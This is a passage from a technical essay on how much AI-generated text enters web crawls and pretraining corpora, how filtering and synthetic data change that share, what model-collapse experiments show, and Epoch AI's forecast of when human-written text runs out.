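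R₀ = √[(βD × βM) ÷ ((γD + μD) × (γM + μM))]

The β terms are the monthly rates at which corpora (D) and models (M) become contaminated. The γ terms are the rates at which filtering or retraining cleans them, and the μ terms are the rates at which they fall out of use. Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. With Wang's baseline values,

R₀ = √[(0.216 × 0.340) ÷ (0.119 × 0.090)] = 2.62

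Wang describes these values as illustrative. One of them, μD, is the rate at which corpora become obsolete, set at 2% a month, or roughly 24% a year. This is close to the 25% turnover in the ceiling projection, but it cannot confirm that figure because Wang's rate is an assumption.

To estimate how fast corpora become contaminated, Wang fitted an exponential curve to six figures for the AI share of web text.

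| Date | AI share of web text |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5% |
| June 2023 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 20% |
| May 2024 | 37% |
| January 2025 | 55% |
| April 2025 | 74% |

The last figure is extrapolated from the earlier ones, as an appendix explains, but the introduction lists it among "recent estimates", as a share of newly indexed pages, with a note that it is a projection. It matches the 74.2% that Ahrefs measured in the same month by counting pages with any trace of AI text, but Wang does not cite Ahrefs. Wang's two sources for the series date from 2024, although two of the six figures are for 2025.

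The exponential curve also fails as a forecast. It multiplies the share by about 3.2 every year and, when refitted to the six figures, passes 100% in June 2025. More than a year later, Visokay and colleagues estimated 23.6%, and even Graphite's count of new articles has stayed near 50%. An exponential curve can describe the early spread of AI text, but it cannot predict a share for 2030 because it has no upper limit.

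## How pretraining pipelines change the share

The projections to 2030 describe pages in Common Crawl, but turning those pages into a training corpus can raise or lower the AI share a great deal. The Allen Institute for AI documents each step for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train its Olmo 3 models. The paper *Olmo 3* describes no step that targets AI text on the web, but most of the steps probably change the AI share anyway.

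### From 104 crawls to one corpus

| Step | Documents left | Likely effect on the AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | lowers it a great deal |
| Drop short, repetitive, spammy and non-English pages | 38.8 billion | raises it |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion | raises it |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion | raises it a little |
| Cut long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion | unclear |
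| Select and repeat pages by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | probably raises it |
| Add papers, code and encyclopedias | 3.87 billion | lowers it |

Pooling old and new crawls changes the share most. Only about 15 of the 104 crawls date from 2023 or 2024. The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that an average crawl from those two years had AI text on roughly 10% of its English-only pages. If all crawls were the same size and the older ones contained no AI text, the pooled share was 10% × 15 ÷ 104, or about 1.4%, compared with 15.9% in January 2025 alone. A developer who pooled every crawl up to August 2026 would have 124 crawls, about 35 of them from 2023 or later, with an average share of 18%. The developer would then start from a pooled share of about 5%, compared with 32.8% in the newest crawl.

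The rules that follow push the share back up because they favour longer pages in English, which contain AI text more often than others. Rules that select for tidy prose may also favour AI text, though there is little evidence for this. In He and Govindan's samples, the rules from an earlier version of Dolma removed 21% of the sufficiently long pages from 2014 but only 15% of those from 2020 to 2026.

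Removing duplicates raises the share because old pages have had more time to accumulate copies. A page from 2014 may appear in dozens of crawls and be reduced to one document, while an AI page from late 2024 may appear only once. The institute kept one document in four at this stage. Even if every discarded document had been human-written, the share would only have quadrupled, from 1.4% to about 6%. For the pool ending in August 2026, the same calculation gives a limit of about 20%.

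When several pages are nearly identical, the institute keeps the most recently crawled one. If an owner had a model lightly edit an old page, the edited version replaces the original. This step is less likely to remove text that a model wrote from scratch. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that a standard near-duplicate search found only 1,729 near-copies among 159.6 million synthetic science and mathematics documents. The developers generated those documents to be varied, so AI pages that a content farm produces from one template may include more near-copies.

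The quality classifier could favour AI text more directly. It learned to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages, and the good examples include two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. A page that reads like a chatbot's answer should therefore score well. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a related problem with NVIDIA's own classifiers. NVIDIA had a model translate web pages from nine languages into English, and the classifiers gave high scores to uninformative translations, including advertisements and everyday conversations. NVIDIA noticed only after training had begun. An extra round of filtering for the public release removed about 10.6% of the tokens. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also found that such classifiers score some machine-generated text above genuine web text. Neither result shows how often ordinary AI-written pages pass compared with human ones.

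Developers are unlikely to give up quality filters over their effect on the AI-generated share, because the filters work. For *Gaperon* (2025), a French-English model family, researchers trained four small models on 50 billion tokens each. The two trained on the most strictly selected web text did best.

The Allen Institute also uses the quality scores to decide how often a page appears in training. It discards the lowest-scoring pages and repeats the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, so any bias in the classifier has a larger effect than it would if the scores only decided which pages to keep.

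Mixing in other sources then dilutes the web text. Ordinary web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens in the final mix, and web pages about mathematics another 2.6%. Academic PDFs supply 13.6% and code 6.9%. If 39% of the web tokens were AI text and the rest of the mix contained none, the corpus would be about 30% AI text.

The other sources also contain some AI text. The PDFs run to December 2024, when many scientists were already writing with models, though most of the PDFs are presumably older. The arXiv papers stop in April 2023 and the Wikipedia articles in March 2023, so both should contain very little AI text. The AI share of code is harder to estimate because the web studies cover only prose. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA added 173 billion tokens of GitHub code from as late as September 2025. Some of that code must come from coding assistants.

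### How much a filter can move the share

The effect of any filter depends on how often it keeps AI pages relative to human ones:

AI-to-human ratio after filtering = ratio before × (fraction of AI pages kept ÷ fraction of human pages kept)

About 240 of every 1,000 pages in the August 2026 crawl contain AI text. If the filters keep 20% of the human pages and 40% of the AI pages, 152 human and 96 AI pages remain of every 1,000. The AI share rises from 24% to 96 ÷ 248, or about 39%. Filters that kept 5% and 10% would give the same share, because only the ratio between the two rates matters.

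Suppose the developer instead runs a detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and removes every page it flags. This removes 173 of the 240 AI pages and 34 of the 760 human ones. The 67 AI pages it misses make up about 8.5% of the remaining pages. If the detector's sensitivity on web pages is 0.93, the value Visokay and colleagues' model suggests for recent English pages, AI pages make up only about 2% of the remaining pages.

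The table shows these filters applied to three starting points: all English crawls through August 2026, pooled without removing duplicates; the August 2026 crawl in all languages; and the English part of that crawl.

| Filter | Pool, 5% | One crawl, 24% | English crawl, 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps AI pages half as often as human ones | 3% | 14% | 20% |
| Keeps AI pages twice as often | 10% | 39% | 50% |
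| Detector removes flagged pages | 2% | 8% | 13% |
| Keeps AI pages twice as often, then detector | 3% | 16% | 22% |

The factor of two is an assumption, since the evidence on quality classifiers indicates the direction of their effect but not its size. The results are also shares of pages, not tokens.

Running a detector over the whole pool would remove more human pages than AI ones. Of 1,000 pooled pages, 50 would contain AI text, and the detector would remove 36 of them along with 43 human pages. A developer would do better to scan only crawls from 2023 onward, because nearly every flag in older crawls is a mistake. Even then, the detector would remove some kinds of human-written pages more often than others. Open Pangram makes by far the most false positives on bilingual pages, and filtering with it could remove more than a quarter of the human-written ones.

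### What developers do about unwanted AI text

A date cut-off is the simplest way to limit AI text in a corpus, but developers who publish their recipes keep adding new crawls. Dolma 3 includes web pages up to the end of 2024. NVIDIA added three crawls from 2025 for Nemotron 3 Nano, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a corpus with data collected through March 2026. Dolma 3 has earlier cut-offs for arXiv and Wikipedia because it reuses older datasets, so these cut-offs are not evidence of a policy against AI text.

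*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives a clearer example of filtering, in which the developers used an in-house detector to remove AI-generated images. This and the removal of duplicates cut the corpus from about 5 billion images to 3 billion. The developers kept images with watermarks or blurry faces but described those flaws in the captions, so they treated AI-generated images as a worse problem than ordinary low quality.

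For text, Pangram markets its detector for filtering training data, and its page *AI detector for ML engineers & data scientists* includes sample code that keeps a document only if less than 30% of it is AI-generated. The page is an advertisement, so it is not evidence that any developer filters this way, and the price makes doing so at full scale unlikely. At the rate Desai and colleagues give for Pangram 4.1, scanning the 9.7 billion web documents in Dolma 3's pool would cost about $3.6 billion.

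Open detectors are far cheaper. He and Govindan estimate that running Binoculars on 1.5 million pages costs about $300, and at that rate the same job would cost around $2 million. Binoculars misses most text from the newest models, but Open Pangram is a smaller program and should cost no more to run, so cost alone doesn't explain why a developer would skip this step. Some developers may doubt that the benefit justifies losing human text. Whether it does depends on how much AI text harms a model.

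A developer could also favour trusted sources. AI text is less than half as common in the best-linked tier of domains as in the whole crawl. But that tier holds only 2.7% of the eligible pages, and it still contains some AI text.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

Some AI text enters a corpus unnoticed, but developers also produce large amounts deliberately. The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page in another form, such as a clear article or a set of questions and answers. Developers do this to get more useful training text from a limited number of good pages.

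*BeyondWeb* (2025) traces the approach to projects such as Microsoft's Phi models, which showed that small models trained on a mix of synthetic and ordinary text could outperform much larger ones. It lists Moonshot's Kimi team and xAI among later users, and notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data in developing GPT-5.

NVIDIA at first used AI to rephrase only its highest-quality web pages. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by rephrasing pages from the next quality level in 110 crawls. It used five different prompts, so one human-written page can add five AI-written versions to the corpus.

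NVIDIA also generated textbook sections from mathematical web pages. A model graded the pages by educational level, and the developers kept those at undergraduate level or above. A model then expanded each one into a section with definitions and worked examples. Another set consists of English Wikipedia articles that a model revised for clarity.

The total AI-generated share for NVIDIA's models is hard to work out. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that web data made up about 49% of the training mix for the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% for the last 5 trillion, but these figures combine filtered pages with rephrased ones. On the model's information page, NVIDIA lists dozens of synthetic datasets in a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens but does not disclose many of their sizes. The 2.1 trillion rephrased tokens and another 660 billion in specialised synthetic sets make up at least about 19% of the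 corpus.

Even with a complete list of synthetic data, the AI-generated share would depend on whether text that people wrote and a model cleaned counts as AI-generated. NVIDIA's list of synthetic data includes 427.9 billion tokens of web pages about programming, from which a model removed menus and other clutter while keeping the code. The model produced every token of the cleaned pages, although people wrote most of the content.

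Other developers give enough detail for a rough comparison:

- *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion generated tokens, including about 6.5 trillion from rephrased web pages, and a training mix of 20 trillion.
- *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-focused corpus of 19.7 trillion tokens, for which the developers generated 4.5 trillion because good Korean text is scarce. The synthetic share reaches 64% in the later phases of training.
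- *KORMo* (2025), on a Korean-English model, lists 1 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic web text in a corpus of 3.46 trillion.
- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists synthetic code, mathematics and instruction sets that make up about 16% of a corpus of roughly 23 trillion tokens.

At the other extreme, Olmo 3's developers put no deliberately generated datasets into the main pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. They saved such datasets for a short later stage of 100 billion tokens, where those labelled synthetic make up about 57%.

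| Model | Corpus, trillion tokens | Generated on purpose, trillion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 6.0 | 0.06 | 1% |
| German-English model | 23 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 14.8 | at least 2.8 | at least 19% |
| Solar Open | 19.7 | 4.5 | 23% |
| KORMo | 3.5 | at least 1.0 | at least 29% |
| Trinity Large | 20 | over 8 | over 40%, if the mix includes all of it |

The Nemotron 3 Ultra row gives the share of the stored text, whereas the row for the German-English model counts repetitions. That model's developers had 607 billion tokens of specialised and instruction data. They repeated nearly all of it, some sets five or six times and another three times, for a total of 2.9 trillion tokens. Repetition is common. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 nano 30b a3b* gives a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens for a model that trained on 25 trillion, so the average token appeared more than twice.

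Generated text also passes between developers. About 70% of Motif 3's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from datasets that NVIDIA released, including synthetic ones. One company's decision to rephrase web pages can therefore raise the AI share of several other companies' training data.

Suppose a developer generates a fraction d of its corpus on purpose, and AI text makes up a fraction w of everything else. Then

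share of the training corpus = d + (1 − d) × w

If w is 5%, a corpus like Olmo 3's, where d is 1%, has an AI share of 6%, and a corpus where d is 40% has a share of 43%. If w rises to 30%, those shares become 31% and 58%. Web measurements can help estimate w but not d, which developers can change from one model to the next.

Developers often set the share by experiment. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training run on Indian languages that reserved 10% of its 100 billion tokens for a blend of synthetic and natural text in those languages. In earlier tests with a smaller model, larger allocations had improved the results further, but by less each time, and the developers settled on 10% as a practical compromise.

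## Training experiments with known AI-generated shares

Some developers generate 20% to 40% of their training data with AI, and the web text they use contains more. To test whether such shares harm a model, researchers have trained models on mixtures with a chosen share of AI-generated text. In the best-known experiments, which used very small models, quality declined when each model learned from the previous one's output. In the largest experiment, a model learned faster when AI had rewritten about a third of its training text.

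### Training each model on the last one's output

Model collapse became widely known through a 2024 paper in Nature by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They started with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model, and then repeated the process.

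Fine-tuning on the human-written articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text did worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. The well-known decline therefore occurred at an AI-generated share of 100%, and most of it disappeared at roughly 90%.

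Even with 100% AI-generated training data, the models in the 2023 preprint did not keep getting worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critical review of this research, that perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

Rare material disappears first. If one document in a million mentions a fact, even a model that has learned the true frequencies perfectly has a 61% chance of omitting it from 500,000 generated documents. A successor trained only on output that omits the fact cannot recover it. Repeated over enough generations, this process would leave only copies of a single document.

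Total collapse is extremely remote. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the expected number of generations before it happens is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the sample's entropy, a measure of variety. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Their calculation assumes that models learn frequencies perfectly, which real models do not. Rare facts also disappear long before everything else does.

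Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model because pretraining a new one for every generation would have cost too much. This limits what the experiment can show about pretraining. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses a similar fine-tuning loop with fully or partly synthetic data. It proposes using a detector to prevent collapse, which would work only as well as the detector performs on text from new models.

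### Adding AI text instead of replacing human text

Older web text remains available when new models are released, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training on generated text. In one, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. In the other, it was added to the original data and all earlier output. They pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories.

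Test loss, the logarithm of perplexity on text the model had not seen, rose with every generation when new artificial data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new data were added to the earlier data. In a third test, the data were replaced but the artificial dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one, and the models still got worse, only more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore matters, not just having more data.

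Linear regression shows why. Suppose each example has *d* inputs and a target, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². A model estimates the weights from *T* real examples. Its expected error on new examples is

E₁ = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

The first model's weights are w₁ = w\* + N₁, where w\* is the true weights and N₁ is the error caused by noise in the first batch of data. That model then produces new targets for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and a second model trains on them.

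If the new data replace the old, the second model inherits the first model's mistake and adds its own:

w₂ = w₁ + N₂ = w\* + N₁ + N₂

After *n* generations the total mistake is N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ. The noise in each batch is independent, so the squared mistakes add up on average, and the error is

Eₙ = n × E₁

If the data accumulate, model *n* trains on *n* equal batches, and its estimate is the average of what the batches would give separately. The first n − 1 batches together give wₙ₋₁, because the previous model trained on exactly those. The newest batch alone would give wₙ₋₁ + Nₙ. The average is

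wₙ = [(n − 1) × wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + Nₙ)] ÷ n = wₙ₋₁ + Nₙ ÷ n

Each new mistake now counts for only 1/n of its size, and 1/n² once squared:

Eₙ = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum approaches π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁. In the middle case, the data are replaced but the artificial dataset grows by one batch per generation, which leads to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum has no upper limit as n grows.

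| Generation | AI-generated share if data accumulate | Replaced | Replaced, growing dataset | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove a more general version of the middle case. When each model trains only on its predecessor's output and its estimates are right on average, the dataset must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse.

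A bounded error is a weak guarantee, though. At generation 10, the accumulating model has ten times as much data as the first model, but nine of its ten batches are artificial and its error is 1.55 times E₁. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of E₁. In this setting, a developer would do better to discard the artificial data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also argues that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

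The language models' loss did not rise, which is better than the regression predicts. One reason may be that models with more accumulated data also trained for more steps. Image generators trained on 200,000 photographs of faces matched the theory more closely. Their error rose slowly as data accumulated, and glasses and accessories gradually disappeared from the faces they generated.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were already AI-generated. The experiment therefore mixed a small model's output with that of larger models, and the results may differ for mixtures of AI and human text.

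### Whether one percent is too much

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) used almost the same mathematics but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that an AI-generated share as small as 1% can stop larger datasets from improving a model.

They also use linear regression, with a dataset of *n* examples of which a fixed fraction *p* is artificial. The artificial examples follow slightly wrong weights. The average squared gap between their targets and the true ones is c², so a small c² means good artificial data. When the dataset is large, the error is roughly

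error ≈ σ²d ÷ n + p²c²

Adding data shrinks the first part but not the second, which falls only if the AI-generated share falls or the artificial data improves.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1. With an AI-generated share of 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and the first part falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. With a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, which takes 100 examples per input to reach. With a share of one third, it takes about nine. The 1% claim is therefore correct within the model, but it concerns datasets so large that almost no other error remains.

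The result assumes that the synthetic data are wrong in a consistent direction, so that their errors do not average out, and that their quality and share stay fixed while the dataset grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. Advertisements and forum posts written by people fit this definition if the test consists of encyclopedia articles, so by the same argument almost every web corpus already has an error floor.

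Giving artificial examples less weight does not remove the floor. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated that the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding the artificial data.

The researchers tested the theory by training language models of 124 million parameters on mixtures of children's stories. Mixtral, a larger model, wrote the stories treated as real, and a small model wrote the artificial ones. As the artificial share grew, the models improved more slowly with additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but it did not in this experiment. When they trained models on artificial data alone, the largest, with up to 204 million parameters, did best below about 10 billion training tokens but worse than the small ones above about 30 billion.

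### Conflicting definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about "model collapse" partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of them conflicting. Under one, a model collapses if its error grows without limit over the generations. Under another, any increase in error counts. Under a third, collapse means that additional data help less than they used to. Others concern lost variety, lost rare cases or invented content.

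Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the first of these meanings and Dohmatob and colleagues use the one about additional data, so both can be right about the same model. In the regression above, the accumulated error levels off at 1.64 times E₁ instead of growing without limit, but additional artificial data do not reduce it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then judged the research by how closely each study resembles real pretraining, where datasets grow, filters improve and new AI text joins old human text. They forecast that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, but they expect models to lose rare material, which may hurt minorities most, and think additional data may help less than before. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the four researchers, had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they were partly judging their own work. Their main objection is still sound, since no developer trains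 exclusively on its last model's output.

Developers also train on each other's output, as Motif 3's use of NVIDIA's datasets shows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses such networks mathematically. A model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that generated the data has stable sources.

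### Pretraining on crawls from before and after ChatGPT

The experiments so far used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and text from a single known generator. Web crawls contain output from many models, some of it edited by people. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the report on the public corpus of that name, includes a test with real crawls, in which the developers trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens of filtered text from each of 96 crawls.

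Some of the stronger models were trained on the newest crawls. To see whether AI text might be a reason, the developers counted seven phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was steady until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. The developers concluded that the AI text did not seem to do drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

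The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 10% of English-only pages contained AI text in early 2024, so the test covers shares up to about that level, before filtering. The test is also weak because crawls differ in many other ways. Some older crawls produced much worse models, and the developers could not find out why. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that the vocabulary, grammar and topics of pretraining corpora began to shift well before 2022. It also estimates that AI text has risen sharply in both FineWeb and NVIDIA's web corpus since ChatGPT's release, so the usual filters do not keep it out.

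Comparing versions of the same corpus avoids differences between crawls. Barbaro et al. ran UncovAI's detector on FineWeb and trained models on three versions: one with the AI text, one without it, and one without part of the human text. The AI text seemed to make the models less capable, and a smaller corpus of human text gave better results. The third version controls for corpus size but not for the kind of page removed. AI text is most common on commercial sites, and detectors wrongly flag templated pages, so part of the benefit may have come from removing marketing and boilerplate.

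Evidence on low-quality text is more reassuring. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared raw Common Crawl with several filtered versions, one of which kept only 28.2% of the tokens. The raw crawl eventually produced better results than all of them. If models tolerate that much low-quality text, a modest amount of AI text probably does little damage. The comparison is imperfect because errors in low-quality text vary widely, while AI text may repeat the same errors, the problem that worries Dohmatob and colleagues.

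### Text that a model has rewritten

The largest controlled experiments use text that researchers generated for training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models at Meta. They used Mistral-7B to produce three kinds of synthetic text from unfiltered English web pages in Common Crawl: rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, rewrites as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters generated from only keywords or outlines taken from the crawl.

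The researchers mixed each kind of AI-generated text with the original text at shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and models of up to 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They measured the models' loss on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Training text | Result compared with crawl text alone |
|---|---|
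| 100% rewritten pages | no significant improvement |
| 33% rewritten pages | same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| 67% rewritten pages | similar to 33%, slightly worse for larger models |
| 100% textbook chapters | clearly worse |
| 67% textbook chapters | worse |
| 33% textbook chapters | better after about 20 billion tokens |

Kang and colleagues used about 400 further runs to look for the best share, and report that it converges on about 30% for rewritten text. These runs tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% figure seems to come from interpolation and from the 33% mixture in the main experiment. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% for small models and small budgets, and rose with scale.

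These results contradict the strongest version of the 1% claim. In the regression example, the loss should reach its floor at about nine examples per input when the share is a third. The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on up to 200 tokens per parameter, and the mixture with one-third rewritten text still had a lower loss than crawl text alone. Either the rewritten text is much closer to the test text than the example assumes, or linear regression is a poor guide to language models.

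The comparison favours synthetic text because the baseline was an unfiltered crawl. Rewriting a messy page into clean prose works as a filter, so a developer who already filters carefully may gain less from it. Using a larger model for the rewriting did not help much. Text rewritten by the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 was more useful than text from the 3-billion version, but text from the 70-billion version was no better, and its Wikipedia-style text was worse.

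Kang and colleagues also projected their results to 8 trillion tokens. They fitted the curves on runs of up to 100 billion tokens and checked them at 200 billion, where the average error was 0.41%. This is a good check on extrapolating to twice the data, but 8 trillion tokens is 80 times the largest run used for fitting. They tested only one generation of synthetic data and mostly measured loss, not skills or factual accuracy.

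Other results with rewritten text come from its developers. Datology AI reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained on its own BeyondWeb product scored 2.6 percentage points higher on 14 benchmarks than models trained on NVIDIA's synthetic web text, and that training was up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. Test questions leaking into the rewritten text could also raise benchmark scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched the generated text for strings of ten consecutive words or tokens that also appeared in its benchmarks and found them in at most 0.057% of documents. This makes copied questions an unlikely explanation, although a search for exact matches misses paraphrased ones.

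*Recycling the Web* (2025) rewrites the low-quality pages that developers normally discard, and *It's All Training* (2026) uses a fully synthetic recipe. In both cases the developer chooses the source, prompt and generator, but has no such control over the AI text that a crawler collects.

### Which shares have had a realistic test

| Study | Largest model, parameters | Most training tokens | AI-generated share | Finding |
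|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | small fine-tuning set | 100% and about 90% | worse; slightly worse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 125 million | 470 million per generation | 50% and more, accumulating | no worse |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | 204 million | over 30 billion | several, up to 100% | slower improvement |
| Hugging Face | 1.8 billion | 27 billion | up to about 10% of pages | no drastic harm |
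| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | 200 billion | 0% to 100%, rewritten | best at about 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | 200 billion | 0% to 100%, textbooks | harm at 67% and above |

Experiments with models of a few billion parameters have reasonably tested shares of up to two thirds for carefully generated text. Developers have since trained much larger commercial models on corpora with 20% to 40% generated text, which shows that capable models can be trained with such shares. Whether the generated text harmed these models is unknown, because the developers did not train matching models on human text alone.

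Experiments have tested AI text that arrives with the crawl only up to about 10% of pages. In the August 2026 crawl, the share was already 24%, and about 33% for English-only pages. Much of this text probably resembles the textbook chapters more than the rewritten pages, because people asked a model to write something new from a short request. Text of that kind did harm at high shares.

The other gap is the size of the training runs. The largest corpora reach 20 trillion tokens, a hundred times more than the largest of these experiments used. If the regression formula holds even roughly, a floor too small to notice at 200 billion tokens could matter at 20 trillion. For example, if the floor made up 1% of the avoidable error at 200 billion tokens, it would make up about half at 20 trillion, because the rest of the error would shrink a hundredfold.

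## Epoch AI's forecast of when human text runs out

The largest published training corpora hold about 20 trillion tokens. The public web holds far more text, but developers have been enlarging their datasets much faster than people write. Epoch AI first estimated when this growth would exhaust the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which gave 2024 as the most likely date for high-quality text. A 2024 version with the same title, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, replaced that forecast with a median date of 2028. The newer version defines running out as the point when a single training run uses the whole effective stock, meaning all usable public human text, adjusted for quality and for repeated passes over the same data.

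### How much human text there is

The 2024 forecast starts from the indexed web, the pages that Google lists. Google does not publish the size of its index, so the researchers estimated it from word frequencies. They measured how often words occur in RefinedWeb, a cleaned web corpus, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google had for each. If a word appears on one in a thousand RefinedWeb pages and Google has 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages.

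The 100 words gave a median estimate of 250 billion pages in Google's index, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl has about 75 billion unique addresses. The counts came from Google's programming interface. The ordinary results page shows about half as many pages for the same words, so using its counts would roughly halve the estimate. The estimate also assumes that 45% of the web is in English, as in Common Crawl. If the share is only 20%, as one survey found, the index would be 2.25 times as large.

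The researchers put the raw text of the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens and made two adjustments:

effective stock = raw text × fraction worth keeping × value of repeated passes

Epoch AI assumed that 10% to 40% of the text is good enough for training and that training on it repeatedly makes it worth three to five times its length. The geometric means of those ranges are 20% and 3.9, which gives 510 × 0.20 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens. This is close to the raw count of 510 trillion because the two adjustments nearly cancel. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

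Both adjustments are open to dispute. Epoch AI notes in a follow-up analysis that FineWeb's developers discarded about 85% of tokens, which fits the range assumed for the quality adjustment. DCLM-Baseline, a more heavily filtered corpus, kept only 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, although some of the discarded tokens were duplicates, which Epoch AI's count already excludes. By contrast, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* estimates that training on all 240 trillion unfiltered tokens could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computing work). Dropping the quality adjustment would make the stock about five times larger. But Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training runs will reach only 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, so the adjustment should remain reasonable for the rest of this decade.

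Repetition has a ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual formula, in which every extra pass over the same text adds less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. If R\* were 4, five passes would be equivalent to one pass over about 3.5 times as much unique text, and more passes could never raise that above five times.

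### How fast datasets grow

To project demand, the researchers averaged two forecasts. One extends the past growth of the largest datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a fixed budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter, according to the Chinchilla scaling laws that DeepMind published in 2022. With C for computing power, N for parameters and D for tokens,

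C = 6 × N × D and N = D ÷ 20, so D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 13 trillion tokens. Meta has disclosed that it trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The two forecasts stay close until about 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money slow the growth projected by the one based on computing power.

If training sets grew 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they would reach the stock of 400 trillion tokens after 3.75 years, in early 2028. This date matches the median of the full model, which has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

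### How training policy moves the date

The 2028 date assumes that developers choose the model size that gives the best result for a fixed amount of training computation. Many instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Fivefold overtraining uses 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the same amount of computation, this takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

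| Training policy | Tokens per parameter | Text needed, relative to compute-optimal | Years earlier at 2.4× growth | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2028 |
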